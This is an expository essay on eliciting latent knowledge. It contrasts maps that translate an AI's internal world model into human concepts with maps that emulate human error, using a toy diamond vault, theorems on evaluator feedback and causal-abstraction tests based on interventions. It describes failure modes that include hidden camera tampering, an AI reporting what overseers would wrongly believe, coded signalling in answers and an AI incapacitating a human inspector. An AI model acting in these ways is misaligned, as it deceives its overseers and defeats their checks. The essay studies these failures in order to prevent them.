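# Observational and interventional tests for telling translation of human concepts from emulation of human error

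## Two models of one world and the map between them

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its questioners cannot check. One difficulty is that an AI that predicts the world well may model it in much finer detail than people do, or may divide it along different lines. Its model may then contain nothing that directly answers a question about a diamond or a tree. Answering such questions requires a map from the AI's model to human concepts. The map takes a state of the AI's model and returns a value for each variable that people use to think about the world.

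A map that matches human judgements in every recorded case may be translating, which means finding the relevant facts in the AI's model and restating them in human terms, or it may be emulating, which means predicting what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, mistakes included. Translation and emulation give different answers where people are wrong, which is also where an AI's knowledge would be most useful. One proposed test for distinguishing them uses interventions, a concept from the theory of causal models.

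### Causal models, interventions and latent variables

A structural causal model describes a system by a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation, called a mechanism, that fixes its value from its direct causes. Influences the model leaves out enter the equations as random background inputs with their own probability distribution. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. B1 and B2 record whether each bulb is on (1 for yes, 0 for no), and L records whether the room is light. The mechanism for L is L = OR(B1, B2, E3), so the room is light if either bulb is on or if the background input E3, presumably daylight, equals 1. The mechanisms for the bulbs are B1 = E1 and B2 = E2, where E1 and E2 are also background inputs. All three inputs are fair coin tosses.

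The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains an intervention as a change that sets a variable by overriding its normal equation while leaving the other equations alone. The usual notation is do(X=x). Taking out the first bulb, written do(B1=0), replaces the equation B1 = E1 with B1 = 0, and the new set of equations determines whether the room is light. This may change the bulb's effects but not its causes. An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters implies a single joint distribution over its variables, whereas a causal model implies a family of them, one for each intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues also let the modeller restrict the list of interventions. In their room nobody can reach the switch or cover the window, so the model allows only the removal of bulbs.

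Observing that a variable has some value differs from setting it to that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days but can't tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas neither cause nor prevent migraines, but someone who sees Cheryl eat one should still put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65, because the banana is evidence of the deficiency. Someone who makes her eat one should keep the estimate at her overall rate of 0.26, because a banana she was forced to eat is not evidence of the deficiency.

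The word "latent" has two uses. In causal modelling, a latent variable is often one that the model omits, such as an unlisted common cause of two listed variables. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, instead call a variable latent for an agent at a decision if the agent lacks immediate access to it when deciding, and observable otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846.

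Two parties with equal access to data can still differ in what they know. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the drone guesses them much better because the operator cannot interpret the laser points. Friedl and colleagues argue that "eliciting latent knowledge" refers to knowledge of what is latent for the questioner, whether the AI observes it directly or only infers it well.

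Their formal results assume that the person and the AI share one set of variables. Without that assumption, a person can also miss a fact because their model has no variable for it. This is common when two models describe one system at different levels of detail. A physicist can model a litre of gas by the motions of some 10^22 particles or by its temperature and pressure, and the second description has no variable for the position of any one particle. Below, the fine model is the detailed causal model of the world that we attribute to the AI, and the human model is the coarser causal model a person uses to think about the same world. We mark variables of the fine model with a prime.

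### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that gave the problem its name, describes an imaginary vault whose owner wants to protect a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and actuators that combine in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow the actions, but they can judge whether the predicted footage shows a good outcome. A search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage people would approve.

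People judge the footage, so the search may find a plan in which a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or in which the camera goes on showing a diamond after the real one has left the building. Tampering is any event that makes the observations look normal while the facts behind them differ. Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor intuitively "knows" about the tampering, since otherwise it could hardly have forecast what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. The argument seems stronger for the tampering than for the diamond's location, because a predictor that has worked out that the camera will play a recording may not need to work out where the diamond went. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, and they consider only cases where they think nobody would seriously dispute whether the predictor knows.

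As a remedy, they propose adding a second component to the predictor, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where people are confident of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer hard ones truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, so that they can describe what success and failure would look like inside such a system. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its direct causes. To reason with it, the predictor or person fixes the variables they have observed and computes probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net as a test case and don't expect real AI systems to be this tidy. But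 a predictor could work this way, so a training method meant to hold up in the worst case has to work for such a predictor.

Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point, while the person's net has one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The desired reporter, called the direct translator, searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match, so that the person's net holds what the person *should* believe. The feared reporter, called the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the person's own inference on them, filling in the person's net with what the person *would* believe after watching the video.

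Both terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, explains the problem with them before turning to language models. Friedl and colleagues say "evaluation simulator" instead, because the grader need not be human. The discussion below is about maps between models, whether or not anyone has trained a reporter to compute them, so "translating map" and "emulating map" are more convenient names.

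The post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the same contrast in symbols. Let s' be a state of the AI's model and s a state of the human model, and let O' and O give the observations that each state would produce. The intended map is a function c that takes each s' to the s that corresponds to it. The unwanted map is

c*(s') = P(s | O(s) = O'(s')).

The map c* generates the observations that belong to the AI's state, then infers which states of the human model are likely given those observations. Suppose that in one situation a cat is in the room, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The intended map c sends the real cat to "real" and the fake cat to "fake", while c* sends both to "real". The post raises the concern that c could be long and complicated to specify, whereas c* needs only the two models. A training process that favours simple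 solutions might therefore settle on c*.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later offered prizes for solutions and listed the cases they had to handle. In some cases, the predictor correctly predicts tampering, but nothing looks suspicious in the human model. In others, no later action would ever reveal that anything had gone wrong, even with more sensors or more time, for example because a convincing simulation has replaced everything the camera sees.

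### A small version of the vault

Four yes-or-no variables are enough to reproduce the difficulty. The example below is built for this text, and its numbers are arbitrary apart from making theft uncommon and hacking rare. The fine model is:

- D' = 1 if the diamond is present, which has probability 0.9.
- H' = 1 if the camera is hacked, which has probability 0.01 and is independent of D'.
- S' = max(D', H') is the signal that the camera sends.
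- V' = S' is the picture on the screen, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for an empty pedestal.

For variables that are either 0 or 1, max is the same function as the OR in the room with the light bulbs. The camera sends what is there unless it has been hacked, in which case it always sends a diamond. The person sees only the screen, V'.

The screen shows a diamond with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901, so someone who observes V' = 1 should raise the probability that the diamond is present from 0.9 to 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the screen is instead an intervention, do(V'=1). It reveals nothing about the vault, so the probability stays at 0.9.

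Two people, A and B, have different models of the world. A's model contains the diamond, D, and the picture, V, with the mechanism V = D, so A assumes the picture always shows whether the diamond is there. B's model adds a variable K for tampering, and its mechanism is V = max(D, K). B knows the picture could be false, but has no variable for the signal and no idea how a camera gets hacked. The hack is therefore latent for B, while A has no concept that covers it. Both people assign the diamond its correct probability of 0.9, and B assigns tampering its correct probability of 0.01.

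The translating map sets D = D' and V = V', and for model B it also sets K = H'. The emulating map takes only V' from the fine model. It sets V = V' and then gives D the value the person would infer from the picture. Under model A, the person infers D = V. Under model B, an empty pedestal on the screen means that the diamond is gone, since V = max(D, K) and a present diamond always shows. A diamond on the screen is genuine with probability 0.9/0.901, so the person's best guess is that the diamond is there. The person might express about one part in a thousand of doubt, but for a yes-or-no answer the emulating map returns D = V' under either model.

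| Diamond D' | Hacked H' | Picture V' | Probability | Translating map gives D | Emulating map gives D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.891 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.009 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

When the diamond is gone and the camera is hacked, D' is 0 and H' is 1, so the signal is max(0, 1) = 1 and the screen shows a diamond. For the question of whether the diamond is there, the translating map reads D' and returns no. The emulating map reads V' and returns yes, which is also what the person at the screen would say. The fine model holds the correct answer in D', but the emulating map never reads that variable.

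This happens once in a thousand cases if cases arrive at random. In the vault they may not, because a search for plans with reassuring footage may produce the fourth row more often. Under model B, that row translates to D = 0, K = 1, V = 1, which the model allows as an unlikely case of tampering. Under model A, it translates to D = 0, V = 1, which the mechanism V = D rules out, so a person with model A cannot make sense of a true report.

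Besides agreement with human judgements, we could also require a map to respect interventions on fine variables that people do not see, such as H'. Intervening in the fine model and then mapping should give the same result as mapping and then making the matching intervention in the human model. Would this requirement rule out the emulating map and keep the translating one? How much would we already have to know about the mechanisms in the human model to apply it?

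## What agreement with human judgements can show

The observational criterion is the demand that a map agree with human judgements on cases drawn from recorded data. To state it exactly, we need to name the parts of each model. The human model is (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of histories the person can conceive of, each one a sequence of events. P gives each history a probability, which covers both what the person expects to find at the start and how they expect things to behave afterwards. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each history would produce. The fine model (S', P', Ω, O') has parts of the same kinds, and the two models share Ω. (S' here is a set of histories, not the camera signal of the small vault.)

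An ideal reasoner who sees the observation ω works out how probable each history in S is given ω, then reads the answer to a question q off those probabilities:

h(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

A recorded case consists of a fine history s', a question q and the answer of a person who saw O'(s'). A map m meets the observational criterion on a set of recorded cases if, in every one of them,

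Answer(q, m(s')) = h(q, O'(s')).

In practice a trainer would tolerate a few misses.

The emulating map c* returns exactly the belief that h uses, so the two sides of the criterion are identical and c* passes on any set of cases, including those with misleading footage. The translating map c passes only if the footage never misled the person. In the earlier cat example, a person watching the footage says "real" whether the cat is there or a hacked camera is showing one. Both maps pass if the record contains only the real cat, but c fails if it also contains the fake one. A recorded case can therefore count against translation but not against emulation, at least while people reason as the formula assumes.

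Translating the AI's belief and emulating the person give different answers only when the AI has worked out something the person has not. An AI that knew only what the screen showed would be exactly as confident as person B that the diamond was in the vault, so both methods would give the same answer. But the predictor also takes in the action sequence, which people can't follow, and may infer from it that somebody will hack the camera.

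### One case in a thousand

In the small vault, the two maps disagree about the diamond only in a hacked theft (D' = 0 and H' = 1), so they agree on 99.9 percent of naturally occurring cases.

Agreement with human judgements rules out many other maps. A map that always answers "present" matches the person at the screen in 90.1 percent of cases, and one that reads H' instead of D' matches in 10.9 percent. A few dozen recorded cases would usually be enough to rule out either. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a map has roughly the right concept in ordinary circumstances.

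Collecting more cases does not extend this evidence to hacked thefts. A random record of 1,000 cases has about a 37 percent chance of containing no hacked theft. A record of 10,000 should contain about ten, but the person at the screen answers "present" in all of them. The emulating map would match all 10,000 answers and the translating map about 9,990, so a trainer choosing by score would pick the emulating map.

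If the trainer keeps only the cases in which the person is confident, no confidence threshold will remove the mistakes and keep the genuine diamonds. When there is a diamond on the screen, person B gives a probability of about 0.9989 that it is real. A threshold of 99 percent keeps the hacked thefts, because to the person they look exactly like every other case with a diamond on the screen. A threshold of 99.95 percent removes all of those cases and leaves only empty pedestals, on which the maps agree.

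Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no doesn't help either. In 1,000 typical cases the screen shows a diamond 901 times, and 900 of those diamonds are real, so the person's estimate of 0.9989 is perfectly calibrated. An emulating map that reported the same probability would be calibrated too, until a search began to select plans for their reassuring footage. Hacked thefts would then make up more than one in 901 of the cases that look fine. The 99.9 percent figure is also an average over mostly uneventful cases. The emulating map misses one theft in a hundred, and it misses every theft in which someone has hacked the camera.

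### Training on an evaluator's feedback

Friedl and colleagues generalise this example in two theorems about training on feedback. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and its reward. An evaluator forms a best guess about the right answer from what they can observe, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it follows a reward-maximising policy under each. Its answer is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes.

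In the first theorem, the evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Every robustly capable agent will then give the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one, because the evaluator's answer earns the reward.

Whether a mistake is learnable depends on what the agent knows. An AI that can tell that D' = 0 and H' = 1 can also predict that the person at the screen will say "present", so it can learn the person's mistake. An AI that saw only the screen could not learn it, because its own best guess would also be "present". Random slips are not learnable either, because if a tired evaluator presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, the most likely verdict is still the true one.

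The theorem concerns agents that earn the maximum possible reward. In the small vault, an honest agent would average 0.001 less than the maximum per question, and real training might never close a gap that small. For actual systems, the theorem shows which way the feedback pushes, and how strongly it pushes depends on how common the mistakes are.

An obvious reply is to clean the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that hesitant or arbitrary judgements no longer count. A second AI could point out how a confident judgement might still be wrong. If a few examples have a large influence on the reporter, people could recheck or drop them. The labels may need to be very accurate. To collect a billion examples without an error, people would need an error rate of around 10^-9, but any rate well below one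 in 10,000 would be enough if the reporter needed only 10,000 examples.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how central label errors are. Christiano and colleagues cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels will always involve modelling the person who supplies them. Christiano and colleagues think errors are probably the more manageable part of the problem, because a training method that favoured the translating map on perfect data should still favour it when the data contain few enough errors.

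With perfect data, however, the translating map only does as well as the emulating one. If guards protect the camera throughout training, so that H' is always 0, both maps answer every question correctly. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers this situation, in which the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training distributions. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an agent that copies the evaluator.

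The proof compares two reward functions, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards matching the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same policies are best under both. An agent that matches the evaluator perfectly on every distribution therefore gets full reward in training, so a training strategy that could produce any robustly capable agent could produce this one. Outside training, this agent gives a wrong answer whenever the evaluator would. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using examples that a human engineer has labelled accurately. The AI may have learned to recognise correct code, or it may have learned to recognise code that the engineer would pass. These two possibilities lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

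### What the theorems assume

"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could return either agent. The conclusion follows quickly from this assumption, but it concerns only what may happen, not how often. Friedl and colleagues put the result more strongly in their abstract, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But an algorithm that scores only behaviour can still favour some agents over others, for instance because gradient descent finds some functions more easily. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that developers know favour honest agents.

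Besides the shared set of variables, Friedl and colleagues assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. In the vault, translating would then mean only reading off a shared variable for the diamond. This is much easier than translating between a fine model and a coarse one, yet behaviour in training still does not identify the honest agent. The argument from the two reward functions seems to carry over to mismatched models, since it needs only two ways of answering that coincide in training and differ elsewhere, as c and c* do. The definition of honesty may not carry over, however. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

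The theorems assume that the evaluator, too, reasons from a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of evidence. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. Person B fits it fairly well, but Person A, who believes that the picture always shows what is there, is a worse evaluator than the theorems allow for.

The first theorem needs two more conditions, both from earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on when capable agents must have learned an accurate causal model. First, there must be two distributions over the environment with no optimal policy in common, so that an agent can't do well everywhere while ignoring its surroundings. Second, the agent's answer may affect its reward only directly, not by changing something else that affects it. This excludes evaluators whom a persuasive answer could sway and AIs whose answers change what happens in the vault.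 Even then, the result holds for "almost all" environments that meet the conditions. The theorems also treat an answer as a single best guess about the value of a variable, and don't cover questions about what causes what.

The second theorem does not apply to two kinds of method. The first uses information from inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for future work. A test that intervenes on the fine model's variables would also be of this kind. The second kind has a known bias toward some agents over others that do equally well in training.

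### Which map is easier to learn

Ordinary training already has preferences of this sort, and people often hope that it prefers simple functions. That would help if the translating map were simpler than c*, but c* may be the simpler of the two. Both maps need the fine model, so we have to compare the length of c with the length of the human model, given that the learner already has the fine model.

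There is some reason to expect the human model to be shorter. People form their picture of the world by looking for simple ideas that predict well, and the AI's model has to predict the same world, so much of the human model may have a short description given the AI's model. No comparable process has kept c short. But c and the fine model together largely determine the human model, so a learner that already has c may need little extra description to specify most of the human model. Nobody has settled which is shorter for a realistic pair of models, and without a specific pair it is hard to say more than that c* could win.

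Christiano and colleagues argue that a translator may become more complex than an emulator as the AI's model grows, because the translator's definitions of human concepts may keep getting longer while the emulator's human model stays the same size. Their initial intuition was that a translator is simpler, because it needs only a definition for each human concept, while an emulator needs the concepts and all the relationships among them.

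One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step by fixed rules. An imagined AI tracks every cell. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell one that moves diagonally. A reporter that translates must store the exact pattern of cells in each object, and that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that emulates people must store how they expect the objects to behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the emulating reporter could be the shorter program.

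The small vault cannot show this effect because the rules D = D' and D = V' are equally short. A preference for simplicity favours emulation only in a fine-grained model that spreads the diamond over many variables but keeps the picture easy to find.

### More sensors and stronger evaluators

If people make mistakes because they see too little, they could install more cameras. Suppose a second camera watches the same pedestal and a hacker gets into it with probability 0.01, independently of the first. An empty pedestal on either screen proves that the diamond is gone. The person is wrong only if the diamond is gone and both cameras are hacked, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

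Adding a second camera improves safety, provided that one hack can't reach both cameras, but it doesn't help tell the two maps apart. The emulating map now takes both pictures from the fine model and infers what a person with two screens would infer, so it agrees with the translating map on 99.999 percent of cases instead of 99.9. A search for plans with reassuring footage can still find one of the remaining cases. Christiano and colleagues add that a world in which people must keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI would be dangerous and unstable. One of the sensors could be a person who visits the vault and writes a report, but in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

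Sensors might help less directly, by making emulation harder to learn. If AI assistants designed increasingly ingenious instruments, the description of what people observe would grow, and c* would grow with it while c stayed the same length. But people would have to understand the readings. Otherwise they would have to ask the assistants how the readings relate to the state of the world, and they would need some reason to trust the answer. Even a very capable assistant may also only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras. A reporter could then assume some upper limit on what people can see and emulate a person who sees that much.

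The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* identifies two hopes behind proposals of this kind. The first is that if an AI tampers with one sensor, another sensor or experiment, which an AI could help design, would reveal that something is wrong. The second is that covert tampering resembles visible tampering, perhaps because both exploit the same unfamiliar physics. This would be useful even if no instrument ever detected the covert tampering, but somebody would have to look for the resemblance in the AI's account of events, because footage of successful covert tampering looks like footage of an ordinary day.

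Labels can also be improved by improving the people who give them. Christiano and colleagues consider three versions of this, each meant to defeat the emulating reporter that survived the previous one. In the simplest, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one, while an observer thinks of three others, checks those and finds nothing. A reporter that emulates the observer now gets the label wrong. But a reporter could instead emulate an observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on something no person knows, such as a way to corrupt a computer's memory through an undiscovered property of transistors.

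One proposal is for the people to learn more, with AI assistants that help them do science and report honestly. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants are possible. They object that training an AI that could explain everything the vault's AI has learned might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did. Gradient descent may find knowledge that works without finding any explanation of it, as when a network predicts how a protein folds but gives no reason. If so, a practical amount of science would still leave a gap between what the people know and what the vault's AI has learned, and an emulator of the best-informed person that science could produce would fail in that gap.

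In the last version, people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best instead of doing science. They find it with a search as powerful as the one that trained the AI. This would close the gap in predictive knowledge, but the best predictive model might have no variable for a diamond. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well and still have no way to tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

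Christiano and colleagues present these counterexamples as possible failures and do not argue that each is likely. Under their worst-case standard, one coherent failure is enough to reject a proposal. Under a more ordinary standard, every improvement in the evaluator has some value because it reduces the number of cases in which emulation goes wrong. If the evaluator could see D' directly, the two maps would give identical answers about the diamond, but then nobody would need to ask the AI about it.

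*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes a flawed evaluator and attaches a description of the evaluator to every training example. It then asks the trained AI for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator labelled any of the examples, so agreement with the training labels can't show whether the AI takes "ideal" to mean an evaluator who knows the truth or only a very careful person.

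### Rewarding answers that vary

Another response keeps the labels unchanged and rewards a property that translation has and emulation lacks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews a contest that drew 197 proposals, some of which took this approach. When a safe diamond and a theft hidden by camera tampering produce identical footage, only a translating reporter gives different answers in the two cases. A trainer could therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the footage, or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state.

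The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. It predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage, then picks one of the histories the person considers possible, using irrelevant details of the predictor's state as a random seed. In the small vault under model B, such a reporter would answer "gone" in about one of every 901 cases with a diamond on the screen. The translating map answers "gone" equally often, but it does so when someone has stolen the diamond, whereas the random reporter has only a one in 901 chance of answering "gone" in any particular hacked theft. The four-variable vault has no irrelevant details to use as a seed, but any realistic fine model would have plenty. If emulation is simpler and faster than translation, it probably still is with a random choice added.

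Several entrants tried to reward useful variation instead. In the most common version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, and the reporter is rewarded more for better reconstructions. Random-looking answers would be hard for the second AI to use, especially if it had limited computing power. But the reporter could send information in a simple code, by varying its phrasing or by giving arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no opinion.

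Entrants answered this by removing differences of wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that the observations and consistency requirements would still leave some facts undetermined, with events on the dark side of the moon as an extreme example, and that a reporter might encode its message in those facts. This counterexample also relies on the pessimistic assumption that such a code takes little compute, and the Center gave prizes to proposals that only counterexamples relying on that assumption could defeat. The footage often doesn't show whether tampering has occurred, so the reporter might use its answer to that question as part of the code. The second AI could then learn a good deal about the predictor's state from false answers. A more direct check would be to change D' while holding H' fixed and see whether the answer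 about the diamond changes.

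## The demand that the map commute with interventions

Removing the diamond and checking whether the answer changes distinguishes the two maps only if the camera is hacked at the time. In the small vault, do(D'=0) empties the pedestal. A camera that hasn't been hacked shows this, and both maps answer "gone". If the camera is hacked, the emulating map still answers "present". A test based on interventions must therefore specify which interventions it includes and what value each human variable should have after each of them. The theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, has a standard way of doing this.

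Observations alone may not identify the right map, even when human error plays no part. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) used only observations to look for a map between a fine and a coarse model that turns the fine model's distribution into the coarse model's. More than one map can fit perfectly. For example, when the map is linear and the variables follow bell curves centred on zero, reversing the sign of every output leaves the fit unchanged. A perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee the true map, and only the true map is sure to get interventions right.

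### Two routes to the same place

The simplest version of the test comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, who call it an exact transformation. A map τ takes each state of the fine model to a state of the human model, and a pairing ω takes each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the human model. (In the last section ω stood for an observation. From here on it is the pairing.) Let P'[i] be the probability distribution over fine states after intervention i, and P[j] the distribution over human states after intervention j. Then for every allowed i,

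τ(P'[i]) = P[ω(i)].

On the left, someone intervenes in the fine model and maps the result. On the right, they carry out the paired intervention in the human model. The map commutes with the interventions if both routes always lead to the same distribution, and the interventional criterion requires this. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

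*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this demand with a vote. In the fine model, 99 people each vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the final count with a record of which side won. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, so ω leaves it unchanged. The group totals have the same distribution whether we run the advertisement in the fine model and add up the votes, or run it in the coarse model and read off the totals.

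Rubenstein and colleagues also describe a failure involving total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results because it is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol that have opposite effects on the heart. Adding the two accurately maps the fine description of a patient to the coarse one, but this map doesn't commute with the diets. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease, and a model that contains only the total can predict at most one of those effects.

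The pairing must also meet two conditions. Every intervention on the human model needs at least one counterpart in the fine model, so that it corresponds to something that could happen. The pairing must also preserve order. If one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, its human counterpart must extend or equal the other's counterpart. For example, if two fine variables always cancel out and the coarse model contains only their sum, that sum is always 0, just as it would be if somebody had set it to 0. The equation alone would then allow the absence of any fine intervention to be paired with a coarse intervention that sets the sum, which the order condition forbids.

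The list of allowed interventions matters as much as the map. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples would stop being exact if the list were longer. If the list is very short, the criterion excludes very little. For example, if it contains only the empty intervention, in which nobody does anything, the map c*, which returns the person's probabilities, passes exactly in the small vault. Person B's probabilities, averaged over many cases, are 0.9 for the diamond and 0.01 for tampering, which are the values in model B.

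### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too permissive to count as abstractions. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models each put all their probability on one setting of the background inputs and allow only the empty intervention. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because a map can send every state of one to the only state the other ever reaches.

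Their first repair is to require the equation for every probability distribution over the background inputs. They prove that this is the same as matching individual cases. There must be a second map, τ_U, from the background inputs of the fine model to those of the human model, such that for every setting u' of the inputs and every allowed i,

τ(M'(u', i)) = M(τ_U(u'), ω(i)).

Here M'(u', i) is the fine state that results from inputs u' and intervention i, and M is defined the same way for the human model. It is no longer enough for the overall frequencies to happen to agree.

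The next definition, called abstraction, adds two requirements. The map must produce every combination of values in the human model. It must also determine which fine interventions pair with which human ones. A fine intervention counts as a given human intervention if the map takes the fine states compatible with the fine intervention onto exactly the human states compatible with the human one. In the voting example, fixing all 33 votes in a group pairs with setting that group's total. Forcing a single person to vote yes pairs with no human intervention, because the group's total could then be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range.

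Beckers and Halpern tie the pairing of interventions to the map because a free choice of pairing can hide differences between models. In one of their models, a variable X2 copies X1, and in another the two are independent. If the only allowed interventions set X1 alone in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, the two variables are equal after every intervention. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, even though their causal structures differ. Similarly, if every intervention in the vault changed the diamond and the picture together, the results could not show whether the picture depends on the diamond.

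A strong abstraction also requires every intervention on the human model, whichever variables it sets, to have a fine counterpart. Sensible coarse models can fail this requirement. For example, a coarse model of a 100-by-100 grid of black and white pixels might record how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Fixing one count by changing pixels can therefore limit the values the other can take. This problem does not arise in the vault, because D, K and V can vary independently.

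The derived pairing can also treat an intervention as doing nothing when it does have an effect. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the fine model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the pairing treats it as doing nothing, yet it changes the energies of the actual object. They solve this by not allowing interventions on the mass alone. The camera signal in the vault, which the map ignores, has the same problem. Forcing S'=1 rules out no combination of D, K and V, but it puts a diamond on the screen. A tester would have to exclude do(S'=1) from the allowed interventions or pair it by hand with do(V=1).

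The last definition, constructive abstraction, requires the fine variables to fall into separate cells, one for each human variable, perhaps with some left over. Each human variable depends only on its own cell, just as each group's total depends only on the votes in that group. Lorenz and Tull describe this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Their version covers only interventions that set whole cells, so the signal causes no difficulty. The translating map satisfies the definition under model B, with D' as the cell for D, H' for K and V' for V. The emulating map computes both D and V from V', so it violates the requirement of separate cells even without any intervention. This does not settle whether a good translation must meet that requirement.

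Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps with some minor technical conditions. If they are right, the rule might not need to be imposed separately. John Wentworth, who reviewed their paper in the post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, thinks the conjecture is false. In the comments he proposes a fine model that shuffles a list of variables, computes something from each, and records the order of the shuffle in a further variable. The coarse model contains the same results in their original order. Mapping to any one of them requires the order of the shuffle, so they all depend on one shared fine variable. A moving diamond might be a similar case, since the points in space that make it up depend on where it has gone. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives other examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Lorenz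 and Tull, who use slightly different definitions, still treat the conjecture as open.

### The same condition for single histories

Paul Christiano reached a condition of the same form in 2021, when he introduced the maps c and c*. He started from an intuition about continuity. A history in which a hacked camera shows a cat is close to other histories in which the hack is slightly clumsier and people can see that something is wrong. The intended map c sends all of these histories to similar places in the human model, whereas c* sends the perfect hack to "there is a cat" and the clumsy one somewhere quite different.

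To make this more precise, Christiano considered a set T of changes that people can describe in ordinary language, such as rotating the camera slightly to the left. Let f'(t, s') be what becomes of history s' in the AI's model under change t, and f(t, s) what becomes of history s in the human model. He then asked for something like

c(f'(t, s')) = f(t, c(s')).

This again means that changing and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then changing. The description t serves as the pairing, because the same words specify a change in each model.

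For example, suppose we start with the fake cat and t is "restore the camera to normal". Applying t in the AI's model gives an empty room and a working camera, which c* maps to "no cat". If we apply c* first, we get a real cat and a working camera, and restoring a camera that already works leaves the cat there. The two routes give different results, so c* fails. The map c sends the starting point to "fake cat", so restoring the camera gives "no cat" by either route.

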